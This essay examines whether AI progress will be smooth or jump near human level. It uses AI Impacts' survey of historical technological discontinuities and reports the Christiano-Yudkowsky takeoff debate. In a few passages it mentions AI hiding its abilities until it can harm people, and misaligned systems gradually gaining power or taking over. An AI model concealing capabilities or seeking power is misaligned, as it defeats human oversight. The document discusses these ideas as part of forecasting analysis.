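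The pyramids probably belong in the same category as the *Great Eastern*. Egyptian builders went from 62.5 metres at Djoser to 146.5 metres within about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Korzekwa leaves many records for tall buildings and big ships out of his study of major advances because he thinks they came about mostly when somebody had the means and the desire to build them with existing methods.

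### The Paris Gun and other neglected features

In 1918 the German army shelled Paris from about 75 miles away with a gun that sent shells 42,300 metres into the air. That was about two and a half times the previous record of 17,000 metres, which AI Impacts credits to another German gun in 1914. Grace's post gives the earlier record as around a mile, but a balloon had reached 7,280 metres in 1803. The jump was equal to 227 years of progress at the previous rate.

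The German army built the Paris Gun for range, and its shells reached record altitudes only because they had to travel so far. To get that range, the army gave up explosive power, durability and accuracy. According to *Paris Gun begins bombardment of Paris*, each 120-kilogram shell held only 7 kilograms of explosive, the barrel needed replacing after 65 shots, and the gunners could aim at nothing smaller than a city. Over five months, 351 shells killed 256 people. The Germans hoped to frighten Parisians rather than destroy Paris. Grace suggested that such a gun might have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had thought it worth building. If so, the 1918 jump came from an increase in demand for this unusual kind of gun.

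AI Impacts divided its 38 trends by how closely each metric matches what people want from the technology. A feature is a desirable quality but far from the whole purpose, such as a ship's size. A performance metric roughly captures the purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. AI Impacts also separated products that people use from technical quantities that scientists measure.

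| Kind of metric | Example | Trends | Jumps | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Size of the largest ship | 16 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | Highest superconducting temperature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Product performance | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All others | Books produced per century | 8 | 5 | 0.6 |

Product features had 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for all other trends. Part of that gap comes from counting the same event more than once. The 73 product-feature jumps come from 48 events, or 3.0 events per trend, while the 15 jumps in the other 22 trends come from 15 events. Counting events instead of jumps shrinks the gap from nearly seven times to a little over four. The gap also depends heavily on ships, tall structures and Atlantic crossings. Without them, the five remaining product features average 2.2 jumps each. The gap is still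 large after either adjustment, and 10 of the 12 trends with a large robust jump are product features.

One explanation is that people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find many small ones. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, guessed that progress gets smoother as a metric gets closer to what people really want. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic gives this some support. While liners were competing for the Blue Riband, AI Impacts found only one jump, of 10 years, in 1884. Later the record mattered less, and planes made four jumps of 19 to 25 years between 1938 and 1974. In 1979 an airliner from 1965 set a subsonic record, apparently without much planning.

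But features are also easier to measure than value. The survey has only three metrics of overall value, taking costs into account, and it found no jump in any of them. Grace warned that these were especially hard to measure, so jumps could have gone unnoticed. She also noted that people who suggest examples may be better at spotting jumps in features than jumps in value.

Trading one quality for another also explains how the first version of a technology can break a record and still be terrible in other ways. Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in 1919 in a wartime bomber that had been modified to fly farther but could no longer carry bombs, and they crash-landed. AI Impacts counts the flight as a jump in the speed of military payloads because it considers only whether a vehicle could have delivered one, although the plane probably would not have been useful to an army that needed to bomb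 another continent.

### Faster growth after a jump

Jumps often come with a lasting change in the pace of progress. Grace saw a sharp change in growth rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Those 14 were among 20 trends with a jump, while at most one of the 18 trends without a jump had a sharp change. The table lists some of the changes, including two where the new technology itself made no jump of ten years.

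| Metric | New technology | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest superconducting temperature | Copper-oxide ceramics, 1987 | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Airspeed record | Fairey Delta 2 jet, 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Light intensity | Laser, 1960 | doubled in about 10 years | doubled in about 6 months |
| Telecommunications capacity × distance | Optical fibre | doubled in 6 years | doubled in 2 years |

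Some of this link comes from the method, which counts the first fast step of a lasting speed-up as a jump even if nothing special happened that year. The finding of 14 out of 15 is therefore weaker evidence of the link than it looks.

Korzekwa suggests that growth might really speed up because the first version of a technology leaves many easy improvements undone, and people quickly learn how to make it better once they are using it. He is less sure that this can explain changes lasting a century, such as those in steamships. He also gives computer hardware as an obvious counterexample, since it has improved at a remarkably smooth pace even though the underlying technology changed several times.

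Whether a jump leads to more fast progress seems to depend on how far the new method is from its limits. Nuclear weapons, copper-oxide ceramics and lasers all started far below their physical limits, and each improved enormously within about fifteen years. Ballistic missiles brought a jump in the speed of crossing the ocean, but little progress followed. AI Impacts understands that modern missiles may not cross much faster than the earliest ones, because the distance largely determines the speed. Shipbuilders did not build another ship as large as Brunel's Great Eastern for forty years. A forecaster who has just seen a jump should therefore ask how far the new method is from its limits before expecting another.

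### Would a different metric or time window remove the jumps?

Critics of Korzekwa's post called the whole exercise empty. One said that for any invention, somebody can find a metric and a period in which progress looks smooth, so a claim of smoothness can never be proved false. Being free to choose the metric and period also makes it easier to find a jump. Even a technology's start date depends on what one counts. The steam engine dates from the eighteenth century if one starts with Thomas Newcomen's pump for coal mines, but from antiquity if one includes earlier steam-driven toys. Another critic noted that the examples came mostly from a project that was looking for jumps.

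The choice of metric matters. In the survey, five of the ten big events disappear, or at least can't be seen, on a closely related metric.

| Event | Metric that jumped | Size (years) | Related metric with no visible jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Capacity × distance of communication lines |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of any man-made object | 227 | Altitude of any person |
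| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 351 | Airspeed record |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 | Explosive power per dollar |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of military payloads across the Atlantic | about 500 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic |

The figures in the last column vary in quality. *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (AI Impacts, 2020) carries a warning about uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks its conclusion holds. For human altitude, the only jump of more than ten years that AI Impacts found after 1800 was Gagarin's flight, 43 years after the Paris Gun.

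Evidence on the cost of nuclear weapons is thin. AI Impacts estimated that each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT itself. Including development costs raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The TNT price covers only the explosive, so nuclear and conventional bombs may have been about equal in cost. Grace added that one plane could deliver a nuclear weapon, while delivering the same power in ordinary bombs took many planes and crews. Nuclear weapons might therefore have sharply cut the cost of destroying a city.

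The size of a jump can depend heavily on the time window used to measure it. AI Impacts compared the 1957 missile with planes from 1937 to 1945, which had been gaining about 18 knots a year. Starting with the 1919 flight instead lowers the trend to about 7 knots a year and increases the jump from around 500 years of progress to about 1,400. With an exponential trend, the same change increases it from 28 years to about 81. The missile is more than ten years ahead in all four calculations, but they don't give a firm estimate of how far ahead. Grace also found that all ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, while the 20 with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. Some of the smaller jumps may therefore only show that no simple curve fitted the trend.

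Still, the objection is much stronger against a general rule about technology than against a forecast about a metric chosen beforehand. In 1957, a government worried about surprise attack had good reason to care how long a weapon took to arrive. For that government, the fall from 14 hours to 24 minutes was a jump, even though passenger planes had improved steadily. Thresholds also help to predict which metrics will jump. A record with an entry requirement, such as crossing an ocean, should jump more often than one that anybody can enter at any speed. The three Atlantic metrics had 16 jumps in total, and the land and air speed records had one. This comparison is rough because three of the 16 come from Columbus's second voyage in 1493, whose greater speed probably had little to do with technology.

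Korzekwa replied that he was describing what usually happens and had not claimed a law. In the post, he estimated a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of his patterns was mostly wrong.

One critic suggested looking at physical limits instead of trends. Before anyone built an atomic bomb, measurements of atomic masses already showed how much energy a uranium nucleus could release, which no one could have predicted by extrapolating from earlier explosives. Physical limits are a good way to estimate how large a jump could be. They are less useful for predicting its date, because scientists also had to find a way to release the energy, and most physicists did not think a bomb plausible until about six years before the first one exploded.

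## Are past technologies a fair guide to AI?

A forecaster who wants to use old ships and explosives to predict AI needs an argument like this one:

1. Large jumps are rare in past technologies.
2. AI belongs with those technologies.
3. Nobody has a strong reason to think that AI is more prone to jumps than they were.
4. So a large jump in AI is unlikely.

AI Impacts reasoned this way in 2018. It had seen no convincing argument that large jumps in AI were more likely than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" would suggest, but it left the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed. The conclusion depends on the three claims above, each of which has problems.

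### How rare are large jumps?

AI Impacts had verified around five jumps of more than ten years' progress when it called the base rate of such jumps extremely low. Two years later, it had found fifteen events that caused robust jumps of that size, and Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought. Calling the base rate extremely low is now hard to defend, except as a rate per year.

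For AI, the most useful figure is the chance that a given stretch of progress, such as the one that takes AI past human level, arrives in a large jump. In the survey, about 14 per cent of all progress came that way. But AI Impacts was looking for jumps, and Sempere's estimate from a more neutral list of technologies was a quarter as high. Dividing 14 per cent by four gives 3 or 4 per cent. The correction is crude, but a starting estimate between 3 and 14 per cent seems reasonable. That makes a large jump unlikely, but a government still couldn't ignore the possibility, because a jump might give one developer a lead that rivals can't close.

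The count also excludes anything that started from nothing. The first Xootr scooter, for example, raised the number of Xootrs from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress on that metric. AI Impacts excluded these cases as common but uninteresting, because an important new technology should also cause a jump in some older, broader metric. An AI that suddenly transformed the economy, for instance, should also cause a jump in how well people can turn resources into profit. If that reasoning is wrong, the base rate omits the cases most like the first human-level AI.

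### Does AI belong with ships and bridges?

Most of the survey's 38 trends are physical records. Only two, chess programs and image recognition, concern AI, and neither jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. This is weak evidence that AI progress is smooth. If a quarter of all AI trends contained such a jump, two trends picked at random would both lack one 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75).

Sudden jumps could be either more or less likely in AI than in past technologies. The *Great Eastern* and the Pyramid of Djoser came from a few people's ambition, in fields with little competition. AI has thousands of researchers and many rival companies, which should make its progress smoother. But an AI system that gets better at reasoning may get better at many things at once, whereas a taller building improves only in height.

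In 2021 a group of people who worry about AI risk argued over whether past technologies are a fair guide to AI, in a long online discussion centred on Christiano and Yudkowsky. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought the general record of technology was nearly worthless as evidence about AI. He compared it to the fact that most shops sell no books, which doesn't worry a customer who is already in a bookshop. In the same way, he argued, someone who knows that AI developers are trying to reproduce human reasoning should think about reasoning and ignore steam engines and telescopes.

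Richard Ngo answered that old technologies can be informative even if they have nothing physically in common with AI, because they are evidence of how rarely great leaps of insight happen and how often people overestimate the difference between a new technology and the old ones. Rohin Shah defended the base rate as a starting point. If he had learned in 1800 that a future bomb would flatten cities, he would have put the chance that it would also destroy the Earth at about 5 per cent, then moved away from that figure on hearing that the bomb relied on entirely new physics. He knew of no comparable fact about AI.

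Holden Karnofsky worried about the practical consequences of dropping base rates. He couldn't see how a forecaster could give a dramatic AI breakthrough more than a 5 per cent chance because nobody can rule it out, yet refuse the same odds to countless start-ups that promise to revolutionise their industries. The investor Peter Thiel had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technology, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to fulfilling them.

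Shah's method seems the soundest, because it counts the old technologies as evidence without treating them as decisive. How far to move from the starting estimate depends on whether AI has some feature as important as the new physics was for the bomb. AI Impacts examined a list of candidates, such as the idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, and found them uncompelling, "but not decisively so". Grace wasn't persuaded by them either, but she concluded that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the question assigned substantial probability to a sudden takeoff by one small group.

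### Christiano's case for smooth progress

Christiano published an argument for expecting smooth progress in 2018, at about the same time as AI Impacts published its list. If a company can build something very valuable this year, somebody could probably have built a slightly worse version last year. That version would still have been worth a lot of money, so somebody probably did build it.

Christiano considered a company that can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. He argued that spending half as much six months earlier, on an AI that could merely transform the world, would almost certainly have been worthwhile, because its owner would have collected six months of enormous profits. When many well-funded competitors are looking for such opportunities, none of them can easily leap far ahead.

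Christiano does expect jumps in fields where few people are working. Individual programmers had done much of the work on the board game Go until the AI company DeepMind put a large team on it, and he guessed that DeepMind's programs ended up about ten years ahead of trend. He thought the Wright brothers got ahead because hardly anyone else was trying to build planes, since the first ones were of so little use. By the time planes mattered, an industry had grown up around them.

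Christiano considered nuclear weapons the best counterexample. Like Grace, he pointed to the energy gap and the minimum size of a chain reaction, and he added that explosive power matters a great deal in war. He allowed that a sudden rush of money could produce a jump. If AI developers went from a historical total of $100 billion in spending to spending $1 trillion in a single year, he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view.

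The survey gives some support to Christiano's view. Most of the jumps it found were in single features, and none were in its three metrics of overall value, though three metrics is a small sample.

### Why a threshold in usefulness might not cause a jump

Even if a technology improves smoothly, its usefulness could jump. For example, a gun's bullets might bounce off armour below a certain speed and pierce it above that speed. If the bullets get slightly faster every year, the gun could be useless against armour for decades and then become very useful within a year.

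The reply is that gunmakers who know about the threshold will work harder to reach it. They can cross it early, at great expense, by using rarer metals, heavier barrels and more research. In an invented example, an army values a gun that pierces armour at $1,000 and an ordinary gun at $100. The ordinary gun costs $50. The piercing gun costs $5,000 at first, and its cost falls by 20 per cent a year. The army's gain from each gun is its value minus its cost.

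| Year | Cost of a piercing gun | Gain from a piercing gun | Gain from the better of the two guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | −$4,000 | $50 (ordinary) |
| 7 | $1,049 | −$49 | $50 (ordinary) |
| 8 | $839 | $161 | $161 (piercing) |
| 9 | $671 | $329 | $329 (piercing) |
| 10 | $537 | $463 | $463 (piercing) |

The army switches in year 8, and the speed of its bullets jumps. The army's gain rises from $50 to $161 and keeps rising as the guns get cheaper. If gunmakers had ignored the threshold until a piercing gun cost no more than an ordinary one, the gain would have jumped from $50 to $950. The extra effort to reach the threshold absorbs most of the benefit at first, leaving a sharp bend in the curve. This would also explain why features jump more often than value.

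The argument works only if people know about the threshold and can pay to cross it early. Neither was true of nuclear weapons in 1930, when nobody knew how to start a chain reaction and no army could have bought a bomb at any price. AI companies can pay for more computing power, but nobody knows whether AI has such thresholds or where they are.

### How slow is a slow takeoff?

Christiano defined a slow takeoff by the growth of the world economy. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

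Astral Codex Ten puts the present doubling time of output at about 25 years, or growth of 2.8 per cent a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling 100 per cent. If output grew by 15, 18, 20 and 25 per cent in four successive years, it would double. If it then doubled again in the fifth year, Christiano's prediction of a "slow" takeoff would have come true, though people would have had only a few years to react.

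According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano had become the best-known defender of gradual progress but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky objected that smooth trends are easy to find afterwards and hard to use beforehand. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the point with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Later, researchers identify the right metric and find that the rate of progress had been constant.

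He gave the real example of DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after skilled forecasters had given it only a 20 per cent chance. Yudkowsky hadn't disagreed with them at the time. In hindsight, he said, people can always tell a story in which the result was normal and predictable.

Even a trend that people spot in advance may be a poor guide to the outcome they care about. Yudkowsky argues that having 95 per cent of a technology may not bring even 10 per cent of its impact. A year before Bitcoin, for example, there was no cryptocurrency that used nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

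*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about nuclear fission. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and runs away if it leads to more than one. A little extra uranium is enough to make the difference. If a reaction starts with 100 neutrons, an average of 0.99 leaves practically none after 1,000 rounds, while an average of 1.01 gives about 2 million.

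Yudkowsky also doubted that economic output would give any warning. Governments might take years to allow self-driving cars onto the roads, and an AI that wanted to harm people might hide its abilities until it could succeed. He expected growth to stay ordinary until AI killed everyone, without economic output first doubling over four years.

He also doubted that investors would find every step on the way, arguing that many important inventions came from places where few people were looking. The Wright brothers' plane took a tiny share of all the money spent on developing vehicles. Somebody might likewise spend a billion dollars on an unfashionable branch of AI before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it, even if the industry as a whole was spending trillions.

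### How each answered the other

Christiano replied that he hadn't drawn his trend lines in hindsight. The graph of Go programs he relied on dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He also noted that batteries, solar panels and computers get somewhat better nearly every year, and he thought a forecaster who distrusts trends ought to be surprised each time. If an AI that could end the world can appear suddenly, he added, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. He offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose.

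Yudkowsky answered that regulation and slow adoption explain why such products are missing. He didn't expect any particular trend to break, and admitted that he could not have picked out Go in 2015 as one that would. He would have preferred to bet on a portfolio of trends, expecting a few to break upwards. The two men found few predictions they clearly disagreed on, because both would normally start by extending the existing trend.

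Christiano complained that someone who makes no distinctive predictions in advance can't count AlphaGo as a success for their method. That seems fair, but Yudkowsky could still be right about the final step, because a threshold no one has crossed might not show up in earlier data.

Soares thought the underlying disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky was about whether researchers already have the main ideas. In Christiano's view, AI's equivalent of the Wright brothers' first flight was AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and developers are now doing the kind of long, steady work that took aviation from that flight to the airliner. In Yudkowsky's view, large insights are still missing, and progress could be very fast once somebody finds them. The best comparisons for AI are established industries such as computer chips if Christiano is right, and early prototypes and the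 first nuclear reactor if Yudkowsky is right.

### Other comparisons and what they imply

Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side answers one analogy with another. Christiano's favourite examples include the Industrial Revolution, chess programs, computers, ships and world output, while Yudkowsky's include Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers and AlphaGo. Ships are an odd example of smooth progress, because ship size was among the metrics that jumped most often in the AI Impacts survey.

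Some writers compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computing, which spread into nearly every industry. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, writes that if AI follows this pattern, its capabilities would improve along with data, algorithms and computing power, jobs would reorganise around the new tools, and laws would eventually catch up. Makrehchi also lists seven past upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and finds that none was a true singularity, a break so complete that familiar laws and institutions stop working.

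Institutions can cope with a technology even when it makes a metric jump. Nuclear weapons are the clearest jump in the survey, yet Makrehchi lists them as a danger that deterrence and treaties have so far contained. A general-purpose technology can also include abrupt inventions that take decades to spread, as penicillin did in medicine. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how fast AI will change the economy than about how fast its abilities will grow.

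Earlier accelerations in economic growth suggest a larger but still gradual change. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which people improved many technologies over decades or centuries and growth rose with no single decisive moment. Astral Codex Ten shows British output as a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution. If AI followed this pattern, it would bring a lasting change in the growth rate, and the economy would pass through intermediate stages like Christiano's four-year doubling.

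But two accelerations are too few to give a base rate. Output is also an unusually smooth metric because it adds up everything an economy produces, so a leap in one product hardly changes the total. Yudkowsky gave this as a reason to expect output to stay on trend even while AI capabilities jumped.

He drew the opposite lesson from human evolution, in which a fairly small change to an ape's brain seemed to bring a huge gain in ability. Christiano answered that evolution, unlike AI companies, was not selecting for science and technology.

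A forecaster who can't choose between comparisons can give each one some weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that AI resembles established industries, where large jumps have a 5 per cent chance, and a 30 per cent chance that it resembles early prototypes, where the figure is 40 per cent. Her estimate is:

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.155, or about 16 per cent

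More than three-quarters of that total comes from the comparison she considers less likely. Doubling the jump rate for established industries would add 3.5 percentage points, while doubling the weight on prototypes would add 10.5. For a forecaster like her, whether AI still lacks a major insight matters more than the exact number of jumps in shipping or bridges.

### Smooth progress can be fast and dangerous

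Even if Christiano's whole case is right, it offers little reassurance, because gradual progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is about as high as the points a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerously steep. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who assumed gradual progress. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

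Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also considers how AI progress could become very fast without assuming any jumps, with ordinary software improvements speeding up the research that leads to further ones. Many proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking computer hardware, and Forethought warns that these measures would quickly go out of date if software improved that fast.

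AI could be dangerous even if it improves gradually. Christiano said in 2021 that his worry about AI had almost nothing to do with how fast takeoff would be, although a fast takeoff would make it more useful to prepare in advance. He has described a scenario in which AI systems whose aims differ somewhat from people's gain more and more power, and people end up with what they can measure instead of what they want. This could happen without any system jumping ahead of the trend, and he doesn't expect a disaster to look like one system suddenly leaping ahead and taking over.

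## Why might AI jump near human level when other technologies did not?

Large jumps have been rare in past technologies, so the case for one in AI depends on how AI differs from them. In 2018, AI Impacts was not convinced by the reasons people had given, but for each one it described evidence that would change its mind. Since then, language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, have reached expert level in several subjects. This has strengthened some of the arguments and weakened others.

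### Humans, apes and a modest change in the brain

Humans and apes separated recently in evolutionary time, yet only humans build power stations. Yudkowsky and others take this as a sign that a small improvement to an AI program could also bring a huge gain in ability. A related argument is that if humans outdo apes mainly because they have bigger brains, giving an AI system more computing power should bring outsized gains too.

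Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. This implies that it left unused some simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better engineers, whereas AI companies should find such changes one at a time. Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the changing selection pressures argument. AI Impacts similarly reasoned that chimp-sized brains shaped for human-like success would probably have abilities somewhat below ours. It also doubted that individual brainpower explains most of our success, because language lets people share inventions. As *any rebuttals of christiano and ai impacts on takeoff speeds* points out, a caveman may have had nearly as much potential to learn as a modern person, but without modern knowledge he could do far less with modern tools. Much of the gap between humans and apes could therefore have built up with little change in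 the brain.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's argument explained why evolution took an odd path but did not show that AI developers would take a smooth one. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which records his comments on Christiano's essay, he argued that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. If those few genes brought so many new abilities, a small design change must unlock them all, and AI developers could come across it. A brain that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to design a nuclear plant. This is a good argument that such a change exists, but weaker evidence that developers will make it all at once, because they test intermediate versions for usefulness, which evolution never did.

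AI Impacts said the argument could become compelling if research showed that humans far surpass apes on abilities evolution was favouring, that individual ability explains our success, and that brain size strongly affects particular skills. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, tried a rough calculation on brain size using chess ratings. In the Elo system, which chess players use, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

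1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. Doubling the hardware of a chess program adds 30 to 60 points, so the faster program would score 54 to 58 per cent against the old one. Grace estimated that doubling a human brain would add about 300 points, enough to score 85 per cent. She started from the fact that brain sizes typically vary by about 10 per cent, so a doubling is about seven times the typical variation. Brain size has a correlation of about one-third with intelligence, so that becomes roughly two typical variations in intelligence, which she took to be worth about 300 points.

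Grace called the correlations problematic but suggestive. If she was right, an AI that worked like a brain could pass through the human range much faster than chess programs did.

Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). Because the models became broadly capable by learning from so much text, their progress is little evidence about what would happen if somebody built a program that learned as efficiently as a child. The argument from apes now rests on the possibility of such a program.

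### One simple method

If intelligence rests on one simple method, developers might find it in a single step, and because the method is so valuable, AI capability would jump. Evolution seems to have found human intelligence quickly, and some people suspect that the kinds of thinking needed for Go cover most intellectual work. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet jumps have been rare. To change its mind, it wanted both a strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

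Christiano thought AI applications had so far depended little on key insights. Yudkowsky offered the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as a counterexample. He also argued that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. AI Impacts had heard a similar claim about AlphaZero, a later program that learned several games by the same method, and said that one substantial jump in recent AI, on a metric people had already worked hard to improve, would make it expect more such jumps.

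Recent results in mathematics support the idea that a single method can achieve a lot. In 2024 Google DeepMind used two specialised systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Experts had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems needed days of computing to score 28 points out of 42. A year later a version of the company's Gemini language model read the problems in ordinary language, finished within the human time limit and scored 35. In July 2026 a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote became the first to get full marks (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

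According to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), Huawei, like RedNote, announced a perfect score, and an investor who tried the same problems on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot said that all four got full marks. If six developers reached the same level in the same month, a powerful general method hasn't given any of them a long lead. This evidence is limited because the maximum score is 42, so the contest can't show whether one model was far better than the rest.

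If developers already have the right method, they mostly need to run it on more hardware, and people would normally expect that to bring continuous progress. The *Takeoff speeds report*, which sets out Davidson's model of gradual but fast progress, describes an exception. One company might buy most of a year's supply of AI chips and train a system with a hundred times more computing than anyone had used before. The report put the largest training run of 2022 at about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of what the world's chips could realistically support. It projected that this gap would shrink to a factor of between ten and a hundred by 2030, because spending on the largest runs would grow faster than the supply of chips. A smaller gap leaves less room for one company to surprise the others this way.

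### Copying a finished system

Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it, so a developer who has just finished training can run a huge number of copies. In a hypothetical example, training takes 10²⁸ calculations over four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, so the developer's computers must perform about 10²¹ calculations a second. If one copy needs 10¹⁵ a second, a standard estimate of the human brain's computing speed, the same computers can run a million copies. The number of human-level AI workers would then go from zero to a million on the day training ends.

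AI Impacts replied that nearly all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but each machine already has a slightly worse one. If a million copies of last year's system did 90 per cent as much useful work as the new one, replacing them all would raise the total by only 11 per cent. AI Impacts therefore thought the argument was confused unless some other large jump, such as one in the quality of a single system, came first. It was less sure about the argument based on the gap between the computing needed to train a system and to run it, and thought it might have missed a stronger version.

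This reply has become more convincing since 2018. AI Impacts conceded then that if human-level software had appeared immediately, it would have been far better than what the world's computers were doing and might have spread fast. Now hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, so a better model mostly replaces a somewhat worse one.

The supply of chips also limits copying. The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that can fully automate it. Full automation requires enough computers to replace everyone who does the task. An AI that could do half of all mental work would automate very little if the world could run only one copy.

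Copying an AI system matters most when it adds workers to a field that had few. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that human-level AI researchers might start with an effective population of around 100,000. If earlier systems could do only part of a researcher's job, adding those 100,000 would be a much bigger change than upgrading systems that could already do most of it. So the copying argument is weaker the closer the previous system was to a complete worker.

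### Human level arrives at different times for different skills

To replace a person, a system must be good enough at every skill the job requires, and by then it may be far better than people at some of them. AI Impacts gave the example of self-driving cars, which might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. Bicycle safety could then jump when these cars become common.

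The table illustrates this with invented scores for a job that needs three skills. A competent human scores 100 on each skill, and the AI's score on each rises by 50% a year.

| Year | Writing code | Remembering what customers want | Knowing when to ask for help | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 43 |
| 1 | 120 | 60 | 15 | 65 |
| 3 | 270 | 135 | 34 | 146 |
| 6 | 911 | 456 | 114 | 494 |

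This system reaches human level in year 1, 3 or 6, depending on whether we judge it by its best skill, its average or its worst. An employer who waits for a complete replacement gets one in year 6 that is nine times as good as a person at writing code, even though every score has stayed on its trend.

The example also shows why "human level" is a poor endpoint, because it assumes that people can rank minds on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that even a claim of exponential growth in intelligence needs such a ranking, since otherwise there is nothing to measure. The *Takeoff speeds report* avoids the problem by tracking the share of mental work AI can do, weighted by how much people earned doing it in 2020.

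Real AI systems have been similarly uneven. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players of the video game StarCraft II in 2018, but many observers attributed its success to superhuman speed and accuracy. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly correct. In programming, *ALE-Bench* (2025) tested an OpenAI model whose rating put it in the top 11.8 per cent of human contestants. The model scored at least 1,600 on only 32.5 per cent of problems, while people with similar ratings did so on 56.2 per cent, so its rating depended more than theirs on a few excellent results.

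The length of the task matters too. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison on AI research problems in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the AI.

AI Impacts answered that replacing one kind of system with another is common, so if this caused jumps, history should contain many more of them. It also argued that people can use a machine's strong skills before it can do the whole job, as drivers already use computers to navigate. In the table, the employer could let the AI write code from year 1 and leave the rest to a person. AI Impacts admitted that this doesn't work for everything, since a human driver can't use a computer's speed. It said it would reconsider if it had overlooked a pattern of such jumps elsewhere, or if there were special reasons to expect one in AI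 that people couldn't soften by working alongside the machines.

Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone, which is less encouraging than AI Impacts expected. Most of the experiments used simple systems that predate today's models, and the results varied widely, so they may not apply to current AI.

The last few missing skills could matter a great deal. If AI takes over a share s of all mental work, people can move to the rest, and each remaining task gets 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as many workers. The *Takeoff speeds report* works this out for a share of 20 per cent, which gives 25 per cent more workers on everything else. The same formula gives:

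| Share of work AI can do | Workers available for each remaining task |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

If AI does some mental tasks and people concentrate on the rest, raising the automated share from 95 to 99 per cent multiplies the work each person can complete by five, while raising it from 20 to 50 per cent doesn't even double it. Steady progress in automating tasks could therefore have most of its effect near the end. The effect on the economy would be smaller, because people also need buildings, machines and materials. In the report's model, with equipment and technology held fixed, unlimited mental labour would raise output only about fourfold.

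### Overtaking human workers

Human ability could act as a threshold even if nature doesn't set one there. An AI slightly worse than a person might be worth little to an employer, while one slightly better could be worth a whole salary. Because people do most of the world's work, an AI that surpassed them could create an unusual amount of value at once.

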